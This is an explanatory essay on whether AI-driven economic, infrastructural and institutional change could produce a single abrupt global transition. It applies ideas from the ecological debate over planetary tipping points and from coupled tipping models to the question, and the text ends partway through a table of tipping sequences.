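# Whether AI-driven change could produce a single abrupt global transition

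## What would count as a single abrupt global transition

An abrupt global transition would be a large change in how most of the world works that is completed quickly and lasts after its cause has gone. Artificial intelligence (AI), software that performs tasks which used to need human thought, may change how economies produce, how infrastructure runs, and how governments and firms make decisions. Those changes could reach most of the world within a few years, reach some countries decades before others, or transform a few industries and leave the rest much as they were. Whether AI could bring about an abrupt global transition depends partly on how powerful it becomes, how similarly the world's regions respond, and how much events in one region affect the others.

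Ecologists, physicists and economists have studied similar questions for decades in lakes, climates, power grids and recessions. Much of the vocabulary comes from them, and they do not all use it the same way.

### Transition, abrupt, global, single

A transition is a large change in how a system works that persists after its trigger has gone. A disruption is a large disturbance from which the system returns to roughly its earlier state. In *Global polycrisis*, Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues (2024) represent the system as a ball in a landscape of hollows. Slow stresses make the ball's hollow shallower, a sudden event knocks the ball out, and the crisis ends when the ball either rolls back or settles somewhere else. While the ball is still moving, an observer cannot tell whether the crisis will end as a disruption or a transition.

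Even after an abrupt change, people can disagree about whether it was a global transition. Lawrence and colleagues argue that the financial crisis of 2008–9 left the world economy in a new equilibrium of weak demand, low growth and exceptionally low interest rates, which lasted until the COVID-19 pandemic. Kose, Sugawara and Terrones (2020), in *Global Recessions*, found that the world recovery after 2009 was the second strongest of the four that followed global recessions since 1950, although the expansion in advanced economies was the weakest. Both accounts can be right, because world output recovered while the conditions for growth and borrowing in rich countries did not. Anyone who claims that a transition has occurred therefore has to specify what changed state.

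Whether a change is abrupt depends on the timescale it is compared with. In *Social tipping processes for sustainability*, Winkelmann, Donges and colleagues (2020) compare the speed of a social change with the system's background rate, and they put the usual duration of such changes at months to decades. For AI, the time institutions need to respond also matters, and a change is abrupt if it is fast by both measures. A ten-year shift in how most people earn a living would be very fast by the first measure but not by the second, because a parliament can pass several rounds of legislation in that time.

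Abrupt changes do not always last. Winkelmann and colleagues report that the share of Germans who named the environment as an important problem rose from roughly 5% in autumn 2018 to between 40% and 60% a year later, after the school strikes of the FridaysForFuture movement. The share had rarely passed 10% since 2000. The pandemic then shifted attention to other issues, but by then Germany had adopted its first federal climate laws, which do not lapse when public concern fades. The surge of concern may turn out to have been a disruption, while the legislation may last longer.

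Global has to mean more than widespread. A product can be on sale in every country and still change the daily life of very few people. A global transition would change conditions for most people in most regions. How large a majority "most" requires is a matter of choice, and the choice should come before the evidence. Where some regions change state for good and others do not, the outcome is partial tipping. (Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping points in complex ecological systems*, call this fragmented tipping and use "partial tipping" for a different phenomenon, in which a fluctuating system has a range of thresholds instead of one.)

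"Single" can refer to outcomes or to causes. If a hundred countries go through the same change in the same three years without influencing one another, the world has changed abruptly, but through a hundred separate transitions. If the change in one country set off the rest, they are all part of one connected event. The distinction matters in practice because a government that halts the change at home may protect its neighbours, but only if the changes are connected.

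Economists who date recessions already distinguish some of these properties. The National Bureau of Economic Research's *Business Cycle Dating* identifies US recessions by their depth, diffusion and duration. The bureau's committee lets an extreme value on one of these criteria make up for weakness on another. The US downturn of 2020 lasted only from February to April, but the committee classed it as a recession because the fall was so deep and widespread. That trade-off suits recessions but would be a mistake with transitions, because a transition has to last, however deep the initial shock.

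AI could cause at least three kinds of change, and they need not happen together. Economic change affects what people produce, earn and pay. Infrastructural change affects the systems daily life depends on, such as power grids, data centres and payment networks. Institutional change affects rules and the bodies that make and enforce them. If all of a country's offices came to rely on AI but its courts, taxes and schools worked as before, it would have gone through an economic transition but not an institutional one.

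### Drivers, tipping points, hysteresis and coupling

A driver is the outside pressure that pushes a system towards change. For example, a cold evening is a driver that makes households on a street turn on their heating. Here, the driver is the falling cost and rising capability of AI.

A tipping point is a level of pressure beyond which a system's own feedbacks carry it into a different state. A chair tilted back slightly returns to upright, but past a certain angle it falls over without any further push. Hastings and colleagues define a tipping point generally as a state in which a small change in a system's parameters can lead to a large change in its properties, and they note that many writers add abruptness and irreversibility to the definition. They also describe systems in which the speed of a change matters more than its level. These systems adapt to a slow change but shift to a different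 state if the same change happens quickly. For example, a town may survive losing five factories over fifty years but not losing all five in one year.

Hysteresis means that a system's state depends on its history, so removing the pressure that caused a change does not by itself reverse it. For example, a village shop closes when half its customers start driving to a supermarket. If those customers later want to come back, the shop stays closed because the owner has sold the premises and taken another job. Hysteresis is one of the main reasons a brief shock can cause a lasting transition.

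Coupling is how strongly a change in one region or sector affects conditions in another. Lawrence and colleagues illustrate it with metronomes set to the same tempo but started out of step. The metronomes soon swing in unison if they stand on a sliding platform, because the platform transmits each one's motion to the others. They would stay out of step on a solid shelf.

The terms used to describe tipping points fit societies less neatly than they fit physical objects. For most large components of the climate, researchers can express the pressure as a rise in global mean temperature. Winkelmann and colleagues argue that social changes rarely depend on a single variable like this. Smoking became less acceptable through taxes, advertising, regulation and the example of other people, all of which affected one another. It would therefore be surprising if societies tipped at a single level of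 AI capability.

### Three routes to a simultaneous shift

A common driver acts on many regions at once, so they can change together without influencing one another. If a developer releases a cheaper AI system in fifty countries on one day, firms in all fifty face the same pressure. Lawrence and colleagues distinguish slow common stresses, such as ageing populations, from sudden common triggers. Their examples of triggers include the Russian invasion of Ukraine and the sanctions that followed, which set off crises in both energy and food.

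In a cascade, a change in one part of a system triggers changes in others. Its speed depends on how quickly each part responds. Hastings and colleagues describe joint cascades, in which linked parts tip at nearly the same moment, and multi-phase cascades, in which a slow part stays in its old state long after its neighbour has tipped. A multi-phase cascade could eventually transform the whole world without the global transition being abrupt.

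The remaining route is a shared dependency, meaning a supplier, network, model or source of finance that many regions rely on at once. Its failure can hit all of them in the same hour, including regions that have no dealings with each other. Failure alone tends to cause a disruption rather than a lasting transition, because users return to their old routines once service is restored, unless bankruptcies or new rules prevent this. But whoever controls the supplier can set terms for every region that depends on it and keep them in force for years. Lawrence and colleagues similarly note that crises can arise when a necessary global flow of energy, goods or information stops, and that manipulating such a flow can be a form of power over others.

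It is hard to tell from the record of events which of these routes a transition took. If the same driver rises in regions with different tipping points, they will tip one after another, the most sensitive first, and the sequence will look like a cascade even though no region caused the next to tip. Hastings and colleagues call this quasi-cascading. The Arab Spring, the wave of protests that crossed the Middle East and North Africa in 2010–11, shows the difficulty. They cite it both as a cascade that spread from country to country, skipping some, and as a case in which a regional pressure, perhaps rising food prices, set off protests in countries with only weak links to one another.

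The routes can also reinforce one another. A rising common driver brings many regions close to their tipping points, and the first region to tip then adds to the pressure on the rest, so they tip earlier than they would have alone. In *Does the terrestrial biosphere have planetary tipping points?*, Brook, Ellis and colleagues (2013) look for a common driver and strong links, among other conditions, in the living world.

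### Why start dates matter as much as local speed

How abruptly AI could change the world depends only partly on how fast it could change a given firm or country, as a simple calculation shows. People who expect an abrupt global change often point to this local speed. Some expect an intelligence explosion, a hypothesised period in which AI systems improve AI fast enough that progress accelerates itself.

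Suppose that every region follows the same curve of change once it begins. A few people's conditions change early, then most people's, then those of the stragglers. The standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average date, measures how far these dates are spread out. If regions start at different times but follow the same curve, the variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add:

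(world spread)² = (local spread)² + (spread of start dates)²

If the local spread is 1 year and start dates are spread by 5 years, the world spread is the square root of 1 + 25, or about 5.1 years. If start dates are spread by only half a year, the world spread is the square root of 1 + 0.25, or about 1.1 years.

| Local spread (years) | Spread of start dates (years) | World spread (years) |
|---|---|---|
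| 1 | 5 | 5.1 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5.0 |

If the dates follow a bell curve, about 95% of them fall within two standard deviations of the average, so the change takes about 4 years in each region. The world as a whole takes about 20 years if regions start far apart, and about four and a half if they start close together. Making local change ten times faster, as in the second row, barely shortens the 20-year transition. If each region changes slowly, the global transition is also slow, even when all regions start at the same time, as the last row shows. The global transition is abrupt only when the spread of dates is small both within regions and between them.

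Much of the spread in start dates comes from the adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a given country. An intelligence explosion would speed up the technology driving the change, and the first regions affected might change very fast. Whether the whole world changed abruptly would still depend on the length of the lags. Cheap and capable AI might shorten them, but they might grow if the leading countries kept their best systems to themselves.

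No single number can describe every pattern of change. If half the world changed in 2030 and the other half in 2040, the standard deviation would be 5 years, but the world would have gone through two abrupt steps ten years apart.

### World totals and the share of the world that changes

If one region produces 25 of a world output of 100 and then grows tenfold, as might happen with AI-driven growth that favoured one country, its output rises to 250. World output more than triples, to 325, even though the other regions still produce 75. If the growing region holds 5% of the world's people, the other 95% live in economies no larger than before.

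Total output can also understate how many people a change affects. Suppose the poorest regions produce 10 of the original 100. If their output doubles, the total rises only to 110, an increase that a few years of strong growth could also produce, even if those regions hold half the world's population.

The slump of 2009 was something like the first case. World output per head fell, but Kose and colleagues found that emerging and developing economies as a group kept growing, as did low-income countries. Advanced economies accounted for around 60% of world output in the 2010s at market exchange rates, so a deep enough fall there can make world growth negative by itself. Measured world growth also depends on how countries are weighted. Over the two decades to 2019 it averaged 2.9% a year at market exchange rates and 3.7% with weights that allow for lower prices in poorer countries. To avoid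 relying on output alone, Kose and colleagues also require a broad decline in measures such as trade, industrial production and employment. Those are world aggregates too, so they show whether a slump is broad across kinds of activity, not whether it is broad across countries.

Forecasts of the pandemic recession measured both its size and its spread across economies. The World Bank's *COVID-19 to Plunge Global Economy into Worst Recession since World War II* (2020) predicted that world output would fall by 5.2% and that the share of economies with falling output per head would be the largest since 1870. The fall in world output alone would not show how widespread the recession was. Brook and colleagues make the same point in ecology, warning against describing uneven changes across the planet with a single global number.

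Judging whether AI has caused a global transition requires two measures. The world total shows how large the change is, but only the share of people or regions whose conditions have changed shows whether it is global. The change counts as a transition only if that share stays high after the trigger is gone.

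## The ecological dispute over planetary tipping points

In 2012 and 2013, ecologists disagreed about whether life on Earth could shift abruptly as a whole. Both sides accepted that single ecosystems can tip. For example, a clear lake can turn murky, or sea urchins can strip a kelp forest bare, and the old state may not return for a long time. They disagreed about how such local changes combine, and the same question applies to regions that AI changes.

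### The case for a planet-wide shift

Barnosky, Hadly and colleagues (2012), in *Approaching a state shift in Earth's biosphere*, argued that the global ecosystem can tip as local ones can, and that human activity is pushing it towards a tipping point. Part of their evidence is the most recent planetary shift, which ended the last ice age. Glacial conditions had lasted about 100,000 years, and the transition to the present warm period took roughly 3,300 years. Most of the biological change happened within 1,600 years, and about half of large mammal species died out. That was very fast compared with what came before, but 1,600 years is still some sixty human generations.

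Barnosky and colleagues describe past global shifts that each coincided with a pressure on the whole planet, such as a change in sunlight or ocean chemistry. They conclude that global shifts need global pressures, which override local conditions, and they argue that today's pressures are larger than those that ended the ice age. When they wrote, the human population was growing by about 77 million people a year, compared with an average of 67,000 a year for most of the past 10,000 years. People had turned about 43% of the land into farms and towns, whereas retreating ice had uncovered about 30% of the Earth's surface.

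The rest of the argument comes from studies of landscapes. An untouched patch of habitat tends to tip once disturbance has reached 50–90% of the patches around it. If the planet works the same way, clearing enough land would transform even uncleared places. Barnosky and colleagues estimated that the world would reach the lower end of that range in 2025. Each person accounted for about 0.92 hectares of transformed land, so farms and towns would cover half the land when the population reached 8.2 billion.

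That date comes from multiplying a population forecast by a constant. It doesn't show whether the remaining land would then tip, and Barnosky and colleagues admit that the true threshold may be "knowable only in retrospect". Their case is also weakest when it moves from landscapes to the whole planet. Neighbouring patches exchange seeds, animals, water and fire, but oceans prevent most of that exchange between continents.

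### Three conditions for a global tipping pattern

Brook and colleagues replied the following year. They define a planetary tipping point as a pattern in which a global total, such as the amount of carbon that the world's plants take up, changes steeply once the pressure passes some level. Local tipping can add up to this pattern if regions face similar drivers and respond to them in similar ways, or if regions are strongly connected, even without those similarities.

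If a hundred regions each tipped suddenly, but at tipping points spaced 0.04°C apart from 1°C of warming to almost 5°C, every extra degree would tip 25 of them, and the number tipped worldwide would climb steadily. If all hundred had tipping points within 0.1°C of 3°C, the number would jump there. It would also jump if each region that tipped warmed the others by 0.05°C. That is more than the gap between tipping points, so the first region would tip the next, and so on through all hundred.

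Brook and colleagues applied these conditions to four drivers and found that none met them. Climate change comes closest to acting everywhere at once, but temperature and rainfall change by different amounts in different places, and ecosystems respond differently. The Amazon rainforest became savanna in some models at more than 3–4°C of warming, while northern forests had a possible threshold at 3–5°C. Those ranges overlap, so this example is weak evidence that responses differ. A dying forest releases carbon dioxide that reaches every continent, but Brook and colleagues judged this connection weak because burning fossil fuels and clearing forests add the gas much faster.

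The effects of land use vary even more. Grazing cattle on natural grassland has very different effects from felling a forest to make pasture. Although people were using more land than ever, total plant growth worldwide had stayed fairly stable over the previous half-century.

Breaking up a habitat can cause populations to collapse, usually when only 10–30% of the original habitat is left. The threshold depends on the species and on what lies between the fragments, since farmland that isolates one species may be home to another. Species loss, the remaining driver, harms ecosystems mainly where species interact, so a global count of species is a poor guide to how well they work. Brook and colleagues cite an estimate that newly introduced species outnumber locally lost ones across about two-thirds of the land.

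They acknowledge a likely exception in the sea. About 200 million years ago, at the boundary between the Triassic and Jurassic periods, coral reefs appear to have vanished suddenly and everywhere at once, after a massive geological release of carbon dioxide made the oceans warmer and more acidic. The reefs were all exposed to the same change and were vulnerable to it in the same way.

Some distant ecosystems affect one another. Farms in the western United States fed migrating snow geese so well that the growing flocks damaged ecosystems in the Arctic. Brook and colleagues think such strong links are rare on land.

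Erle Ellis, who co-wrote the paper, described the limits of its claim in Anthroecology's *Global tipping points in the terrestrial biosphere?* The claim covers life on land but not the climate, which he thought might be heading for its own global tipping point. The claim also rests on expert judgement, because no global model was good enough to test it.

In *Worrying about global tipping points distracts from real planetary threats*, Brook and Bradshaw point out that people have already shifted as much as four-fifths of the biosphere into new states without a planetary tipping point. These shifts happened one locality at a time, over centuries and millennia. Judged by the share of the world affected, this slow change is a global transition.

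### Hidden shifts, broken isolation and evolution

Hughes, Carpenter and colleagues (2013) answered in *Multiscale regime shifts and planetary boundaries* that a planetary tipping point need not look sudden. A tipping point describes where a system settles at each level of pressure, and the system may take a very long time to get there. After the last ice age, ecosystems kept changing for millennia after the ice sheets had melted. A scientist watching them over a forty-year career would have seen gradual change, even if they had passed the tipping point long before. Hughes and colleagues add that ancient shifts were global even though the world was not uniform then and distant ecosystems were only weakly connected.

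This reply defends the idea of a planetary tipping point by allowing the shift to be slow, but a shift that takes a thousand years is not abrupt. The argument is also hard to test, because a smooth record is consistent with both a hidden shift and no shift. It does identify a gap in the test that Brook and colleagues used, since a system can become unable to return to its old state long before any global total changes sharply.

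Hughes and colleagues also dispute that the world's regions are still isolated. Shipping, trade and migration carry species across barriers that used to stop them. The Mediterranean had almost 1,000 introduced species, with about 25 more arriving each year, and the Galápagos Islands had more than 1,400 invasive ones. Connections between regions can help a damaged ecosystem recover by letting animals recolonise it, but can also spread disease and invasive species. Hughes and colleagues do not claim to know whether enough local shifts could set off a global one, and they say strong opinions on both sides sometimes rest on unproven assumptions.

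Their paper also cites an estimate that undermines the 50% threshold, though they do not use it that way. According to that estimate, people had significantly altered half of the world's land habitats by 1750, about 275 years before the date Barnosky and colleagues gave for reaching the halfway mark. The date of the halfway mark depends almost entirely on what counts as transformed land.

Lenton and Williams (2013), in *On the Origin of Planetary-Scale Tipping Points*, argue that past global tipping points were rare and arose in the coupled dynamics of the whole planet, rather than in the local dynamics of weakly interacting ecosystems. On this view, counting tipped ecosystems is the wrong way to look for a planetary shift, because the change happens in something they all share, such as the atmosphere. Lenton and Williams add that evolutionary innovations triggered past global transformations,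 so a theory of tipping points needs to include evolution as well as networks.

The rise of oxygen is a good candidate for a planetary tipping point. About 2.4 billion years ago, atmospheric oxygen increased at least a thousandfold, from less than a hundred-thousandth of its present level to more than a hundredth. In *Bistability of atmospheric oxygen and the Great Oxidation*, Goldblatt, Lenton and Watson (2006) found that the evolution of oxygen-releasing photosynthesis made two stable levels of oxygen possible. But the rise probably came long after microbes evolved this kind of photosynthesis.

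Other researchers doubt that innovations set the timing. Alcott and co-authors note that the jumps in oxygen do not clearly match either evolutionary or tectonic events. all-geo's *Oxygenation of Earth's atmosphere may not have required a trigger event* (2019) summarises research in which slow oxidation of the Earth's surface and feedbacks among phosphorus, carbon and oxygen are enough to produce three abrupt jumps. If that is right, photosynthesis made the change possible, but slow chemical processes determined its timing.

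### Evidence since 2013

Later research has strengthened the case for regional tipping much more than the case for planetary tipping. In *Status of Earth system tipping points*, Armstrong McKay, Buxton and colleagues (2025) have high confidence that parts of the Amazon can tip locally, medium confidence that whole regions of it can, and low confidence that the entire forest can. They have medium confidence both that mountain glaciers can tip regionally and that they cannot tip globally. Brook and colleagues would expect this pattern. The ratings cover only whether tipping is possible over the coming centuries to millennia, not how likely it is.

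Coral reefs again look closest to an exception. They suffered their worst bleaching on record in 2023–25, and global warming has passed 1.2°C, the central estimate of their tipping point. The same pressure is affecting reefs in many seas at once, as it did 200 million years ago.

Connections look stronger among the large parts of the climate system than among ecosystems on land. Armstrong McKay and colleagues assessed 20 interactions and found that in most, tipping in one part destabilises another. *Tipping points and cascading transitions* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible chain in which melting Arctic ice adds fresh water to the North Atlantic and weakens the ocean circulation there, which reduces rainfall over South America. The Amazon forest would then die back and release carbon, and the extra warming could destabilise the ice of West Antarctica.

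The links in this chain are uncertain. Armstrong McKay and colleagues think a collapse of the Atlantic circulation might help to stabilise the southern Amazon, so researchers disagree about the direction of that effect. Cascades involving ice sheets would also be slow. Greenland's ice, for example, would take between 1,000 and 10,000 years to collapse.

Brook and Ellis kept to their view in a later chapter with Jessie Buettel, *What is the evidence for planetary tipping points?*, where they found little evidence for planetary thresholds outside the climate system.

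### Economies in place of ecosystems

None of these ecologists was writing about AI, but their conditions carry over to it fairly directly. Economies have the right kind of feedbacks. Fang and colleagues describe how a new technology can take over once larger-scale production makes it cheaper, experience makes it better and people copy their neighbours. Lenton (2025), in *Why some tipping points may be positive for the planet*, cites electric vehicles and solar power as signs that societies can tip.

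For the drivers to be alike, AI would have to put similar pressure on every region. A developer can charge the same price worldwide, but the pressure also depends on local wages. Suppose an AI system does an hour of clerical work for $3. A firm that pays its clerks $30 an hour would save 90% by switching, while a firm that pays $2 would lose money. The pressure therefore reaches high-wage countries first. If the price then fell to 10 cents, both firms would save at least 95%. If the price fell quickly enough, the pressure could soon be similar almost everywhere.

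Countries are less likely to respond in the same way. A country that depends on call centres has different jobs at risk from one where most people farm small plots, and their labour laws, banks and schools also differ. This variety should make the combined global change more gradual, as it does in ecology. Office work may be the closest counterpart to the coral reefs, because firms in many countries keep accounts, draft contracts and answer customers in much the same way.

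The main difference between economies and ecosystems is that economies are more strongly connected. They trade, lend to one another, and often rent computing power from the same few companies. AI can therefore affect a region that doesn't use it. If insurers in one country automate their claims, the foreign firm that used to process them loses that work, much as American farms changed the Arctic without anyone farming there. Since strong connections alone can be enough to produce a single global shift, the case for one is stronger for economies than for ecosystems on land. But trade can also soften a shock, because a firm that loses one customer may find another abroad.

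Software crosses borders more easily than species do. A species has to reach new territory, survive the climate, find food and breed, and it can take centuries to spread to its full range. A complete copy of a program arrives within minutes, but it still needs computers, electricity and legal permission, and its users have to reorganise their work around it. Copying therefore speeds up AI's arrival much more than it speeds up changes in how people work.

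Lenton and Williams's account of innovation may fit AI better than a count of how many regions have tipped. Photosynthesis spread because the cells that had it multiplied, and the oxygen they released changed the air for every organism, including those that could not photosynthesise. AI software is also easy to copy, and heavy use of it could change things that all countries share, such as world prices or the balance of military power. Those changes would affect even a country that banned AI at home. But if oxygen is a guide, an innovation can exist for a very long time before it transforms the world around it, so the date when capable AI becomes available may be little help in predicting when a transition would happen.

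The hidden shift that Hughes and colleagues describe could also happen in an economy. Suppose firms give AI the work trainees used to do and stop hiring trainees. Output stays steady for twenty years because experienced staff keep working. When they retire, nobody can do the work without AI, and going back would mean training a new generation, even though world output never jumped.

### Where the analogy breaks

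People, unlike lakes, react to forecasts. Students may avoid a profession because they expect AI to take it over, so a change can begin before the technology is ready. A government that expects job losses can prepare for them, which may make the change milder than forecast.

People also copy one another on purpose, across any distance. A business method or a law can appear in ten countries within a year, even if those countries trade little with one another. Both AI and the rules that restrain it can spread this way.

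Resistance and regulation matter even more, because they act on the driver. A land ecosystem has very little influence on the warming that affects it, but a government can tax AI, ban some uses of it or limit sales of the chips it runs on, and unions and customers can make it harder for firms to adopt. Adoption also affects the driver, since users' payments can fund more capable systems. Brook and colleagues could treat drivers and responses as largely separate, but with AI each partly determines the other.

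Human choices could make a global shift more or less simultaneous. If countries choose different policies, their changes will spread over more years. If every government fears its rivals will gain an advantage from AI, many may drop their restrictions at the same time. People can also restore an old arrangement if someone has kept the skills and records, whereas an extinct species does not come back.

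For these reasons, no threshold from ecology applies to AI. The 50–90% range describes patches of habitat, and even for a single forest, the Amazon, Lenton (2019) reports in *Tipping points too risky to bet against* that estimates of the tipping point range from 20% to 40% forest loss. The share of firms that would have to adopt AI before the rest had to follow would be harder still to estimate, because each firm's decision depends on what it expects the others to do.

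## Mathematical models of linked regions that can tip

The ecologists left open how strong the links between regions must be before a shift in one sets off a shift in another. Brummitt, Barnett and D'Souza (2018) worked this out in *Coupled catastrophes* for about the simplest system that can tip. Economists and sociologists had separately modeled business cycles, currency crises, new technologies and revolutions, and in each model a country can settle into either of two states. Brummitt and colleagues kept only what those models have in common and linked several of the resulting simple systems.

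### One region under rising pressure

Let x describe the state of a region's economy. Negative values stand for the old way of working and positive values for a new one. The state changes over time according to

dx/dt = −x³ + x + a

The left side is the speed at which x changes. On the right, the term x pushes the economy away from the middle, towards whichever side it is already on, and the term −x³ limits how far it goes. The term a is the outside pressure, which for AI would reflect its falling cost and rising capability. With no pressure (a = 0), the economy settles at either −1 or +1.

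An economy in the old state can absorb some pressure before it tips. It rests where the terms on the right sum to zero, so a = x³ − x. As the pressure a rises from zero, the resting point rises from x = −1 until x³ − x reaches its highest value for any negative x. The tipping point is at this maximum, where the slope, 3x² − 1, is zero. There x = −1/√3, or about −0.577, and a = 2/(3√3), or about 0.385. Beyond that pressure the old state no longer exists, and the economy jumps to x ≈ 1.155.

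If the pressure drops back to zero after the jump, the economy stays in its new state, at +1. It returns to the old state only if the pressure falls below −0.385. This gap between the upward and downward thresholds is the model's hysteresis.

### How close a second region has to be

Suppose this region is a large economy with a smaller neighbour. The large economy affects the neighbour, but the neighbour is too small to affect it in return. The neighbour's state, y, follows

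dy/dt = −y³ + y + b + sx

Here b is the neighbour's own pressure and s is the coupling strength. The neighbour tips when its total pressure, b + sx, passes 0.385.

Just before the large economy tips, x is −0.577, so a neighbour with b above 0.385 + 0.577s has already tipped. Just afterwards, x is 1.155, and any neighbour with b above 0.385 − 1.155s tips too. The two economies therefore tip together if b lies between those two thresholds, a range 1.73s wide.

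| Coupling (s) | Range of b in which both jump together | Width |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.27 to 0.44 | 0.17 |
| 0.2 | 0.15 to 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 0.3 | 0.04 to 0.56 | 0.52 |

(The supplement to *Coupled catastrophes* prints a higher upper end, 0.50 for s = 0.1, which does not follow from the equations.)

Weak coupling can only tip a neighbour that is already close to tipping. With a coupling of 0.1, the neighbour must already be 70% of the way from zero pressure to its tipping point. With a coupling of 0.3, 10% of the way is enough, and above one third, even a neighbour under no pressure of its own would tip.

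If AI raises the pressure in both economies by 0.05 a year, these distances equal 2.3 years for a coupling of 0.1 and 6.9 years for a coupling of 0.3. When the large economy tips, a neighbour that would otherwise have tipped within that time tips with it. The same result holds when one economy influences many others, so a single large economy could tip every region within that distance at once. Coupling of this kind narrows the spread of start dates, and that spread largely determines how abrupt a global change can be.

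While the large economy remains in its old state, x is negative and the coupling subtracts from the neighbour's pressure. If the large economy is under no pressure (x = −1) and s is 0.3, the neighbour tips only when b passes 0.685, instead of 0.385. For example, a small country gains less from automating its offices if its main customers still insist on paper contracts and human signatures. Strong coupling therefore delays early movers and later makes a whole group tip together. It also makes the change harder to reverse, because once the large economy has tipped, the neighbour's own pressure would have to fall to about −0.73 before it returned to its old state.

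All this assumes that one economy's shift encourages the next. Brummitt and colleagues also look at negative coupling, in which one economy's shift discourages the next. That could happen with AI if the leading economy drew in the capital and engineers that others needed. With s at −0.1, the large economy's tipping raises its neighbour's tipping point from about 0.33 to about 0.50, so some regions might never follow.

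### Shifts that skip a region

The neighbour may in turn influence a third economy, which can tip even if the neighbour does not. Suppose the coupling is 0.2 for both links and the neighbour's own pressure is 0.1, slightly too low for it to tip. When the large economy jumps, the neighbour stays in its old state but moves within it, from about −1.01 to −0.75. This movement adds 0.05 to the pressure on the third economy, which tips if its own pressure is between 0.53 and 0.59.

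Brummitt and colleagues use the term hopping for an abrupt change that skips one economy and tips the next. For example, a country with strong labour laws might keep its offices much as they were while buying cheaper automated services from abroad, and the orders it stopped placing could tip a poorer supplier. The supplier would have to be very close to tipping already. If the first country's own pressure were 0.2 instead of 0.1, it would tip as well, and the supplier would follow at any pressure between 0.15 and 0.58, a range about eight times as wide as the one that allows hopping.

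Many standard models of cascades rule out hopping because each member of a network passes on either a full shock or nothing. Brummitt and colleagues compare hopping to an infection that travels through a person without symptoms. They suggest that it may have happened after the 2008 financial crisis, when hundreds of small American banks failed but few large ones did. If so, smaller changes at the large banks were enough to bring down small ones, and a regulator who watched only for collapses among the large banks would have missed those changes.

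### Hops in the Arab Spring

Brummitt and colleagues looked for hops in the Arab Spring, using the dates on which protests began in 20 countries, starting with Tunisia on 18 December 2010. They measured coupling by Facebook's list of the five foreign countries where each country's users had the most friends. They then checked which national conditions were associated with early protests, since those conditions might show how close each country had been to tipping.

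Unemployment gave the clearest result. Across 16 countries, each extra percentage point of unemployment was associated with protests starting about 3.2 days earlier (standard error 1.6 days). If there were no real link, a result this strong would occur about 6% of the time. Internet access predicted little, and consumer food prices explained only about 1% of the variation in start dates. This is evidence against food prices as the common driver, but it isn't decisive because the original claim was about world commodity prices, which spiked when consumer prices did not.

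Some evidence suggested that protests spread between neighbouring countries. Eleven of the 20 countries bordered one where protests had begun earlier. A pattern this strong was rare when Brummitt and colleagues shuffled the dates at random (p = 0.02). The equivalent test for Facebook links gave weaker evidence of spread (p = 0.16).

A hop is a chain of three countries along which influence could have run, but in which the middle country protested last or not at all. For example, Saudi users had more Facebook friends in Egypt than in any other country, and Bahraini users had more in Saudi Arabia than in any other, so influence could have run from Egypt through Saudi Arabia to Bahrain. Protests began in Egypt on 25 January 2011 and in Bahrain on 14 February, but not in Saudi Arabia until 15 March. There were ten hops, more than in 93.3% of the versions with random protest dates.

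This falls a little short of the usual 95% standard, and the ten chains are not independent, since most of them end in Bahrain. Direct contact could also explain an apparent hop. Jordanians and Omanis spent 8.3 million minutes on the phone to each other in 2010, which accounts for two of the ten chains, and television or Twitter may account for others. The Facebook lists date from 2012, after most of the protests had begun. Brummitt and colleagues call their evidence circumstantial. It also concerns the start of protests, so it cannot show whether lasting political change spread the same way.

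### When only part of the world tips

The models above treat each region as a single point, wholly in one state or the other. Bastiaansen, Dijkstra and von der Heydt (2021) apply the same kind of equation to a continuous landscape in *Partial tipping in a spatially heterogeneous world*. Every place can tip, and transport pulls each one towards the state of its neighbours. In the climate, transport is the movement of heat, water or seeds, and in an economy it could be trade, migration or the copying of a neighbour's methods.

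If conditions are the same everywhere and both states are present, the front between them usually moves. In the image of a ball in a landscape, the state with the deeper hollow spreads into the area held by the other. In the equation used here, the new state advances when the pressure is above zero, and the old state advances when it is below zero. At exactly zero, the hollows are equally deep and neither state advances. This balance is called the Maxwell point.

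A pressure of 0.1 is far too low to tip any place by itself, but a large enough patch of the new state would spread across the whole landscape. The change would be global and lasting, but not necessarily abrupt, because the front moves at a steady speed and takes twice as long to cross a landscape twice as wide. Fronts also affect how easily a change can be reversed. The old state starts to spread back once the pressure drops below zero if some places are still in it, but otherwise it doesn't return until the pressure falls to −0.385.

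Differences between real places can stop a front. It halts where local conditions are at the Maxwell point, and part of the landscape stays in each state for as long as the pressure stays the same, which is called partial tipping. In one example, Bastiaansen and colleagues let the pressure vary smoothly from 0.5 above average in the middle to 0.5 below average at the edges. Their theory implies the following results as the average pressure slowly rises.

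| Average pressure | Share tipped, very weak transport | Share tipped, very strong transport |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0% | 0% |
| −0.1 | 44% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 63% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 80% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% |

When transport is weak, the middle of the landscape tips early and a front spreads outward until more than two-fifths of the landscape has changed. The changed share then rises gradually. A graph of the total would show an early jump, even though most places had not yet changed.

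Strong transport removes the mixed outcomes. It evens out the differences so thoroughly that every place responds to the average pressure, and the landscape stays in its old state until that average passes 0.385 and then tips as a whole. At an average of 0.2, the pressure in the middle is 0.7, far above the level at which it would tip on its own, but the places around it keep it from tipping. How strong the transport must be depends on the size of the landscape, because a front between tipped and untipped areas needs room. A landscape half as wide needs only a quarter of the transport to eliminate the front.

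Cheaper trade and communication have much the same effect as shrinking the landscape, so partial tipping should be less likely, and a shift of the whole world should come later but be more complete. The analogy is limited because Bastiaansen and colleagues assume that conditions change gently from one place to the next and that each place affects only its neighbours. Wages, laws and languages can change sharply at a border, and an AI service can reach the far side of the world as easily as the next town.

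### Fast systems behind slow ones

The models so far treat a region's jump as practically instantaneous. In *The role of coupling and timescales for interacting tipping elements*, Ritchie, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2026) give each jump a duration. An upstream system influences a downstream one, and either may be much faster than the other. For example, the upstream system might be the reorganisation of work in large companies, which takes years, and the downstream system might be a stock market, which reacts in days. Ritchie and colleagues find seven possible sequences.

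| Sequence | Possible if downstream is much faster | Possible if downstream is much slower |
|---|---|---|
| Only the upstream system tips | Yes | Yes |
| Downstream starts after upstream has finished | Yes | Yes |
| Downstream starts during the upstream shift and finishes later | Yes | Yes |
| Downstream starts first, and upstream starts before it has finished | Yes | Yes |
| Downstream finishes before upstream starts | Yes | Yes |
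| Downstream starts and finishes during the upstream shift | Yes | No |
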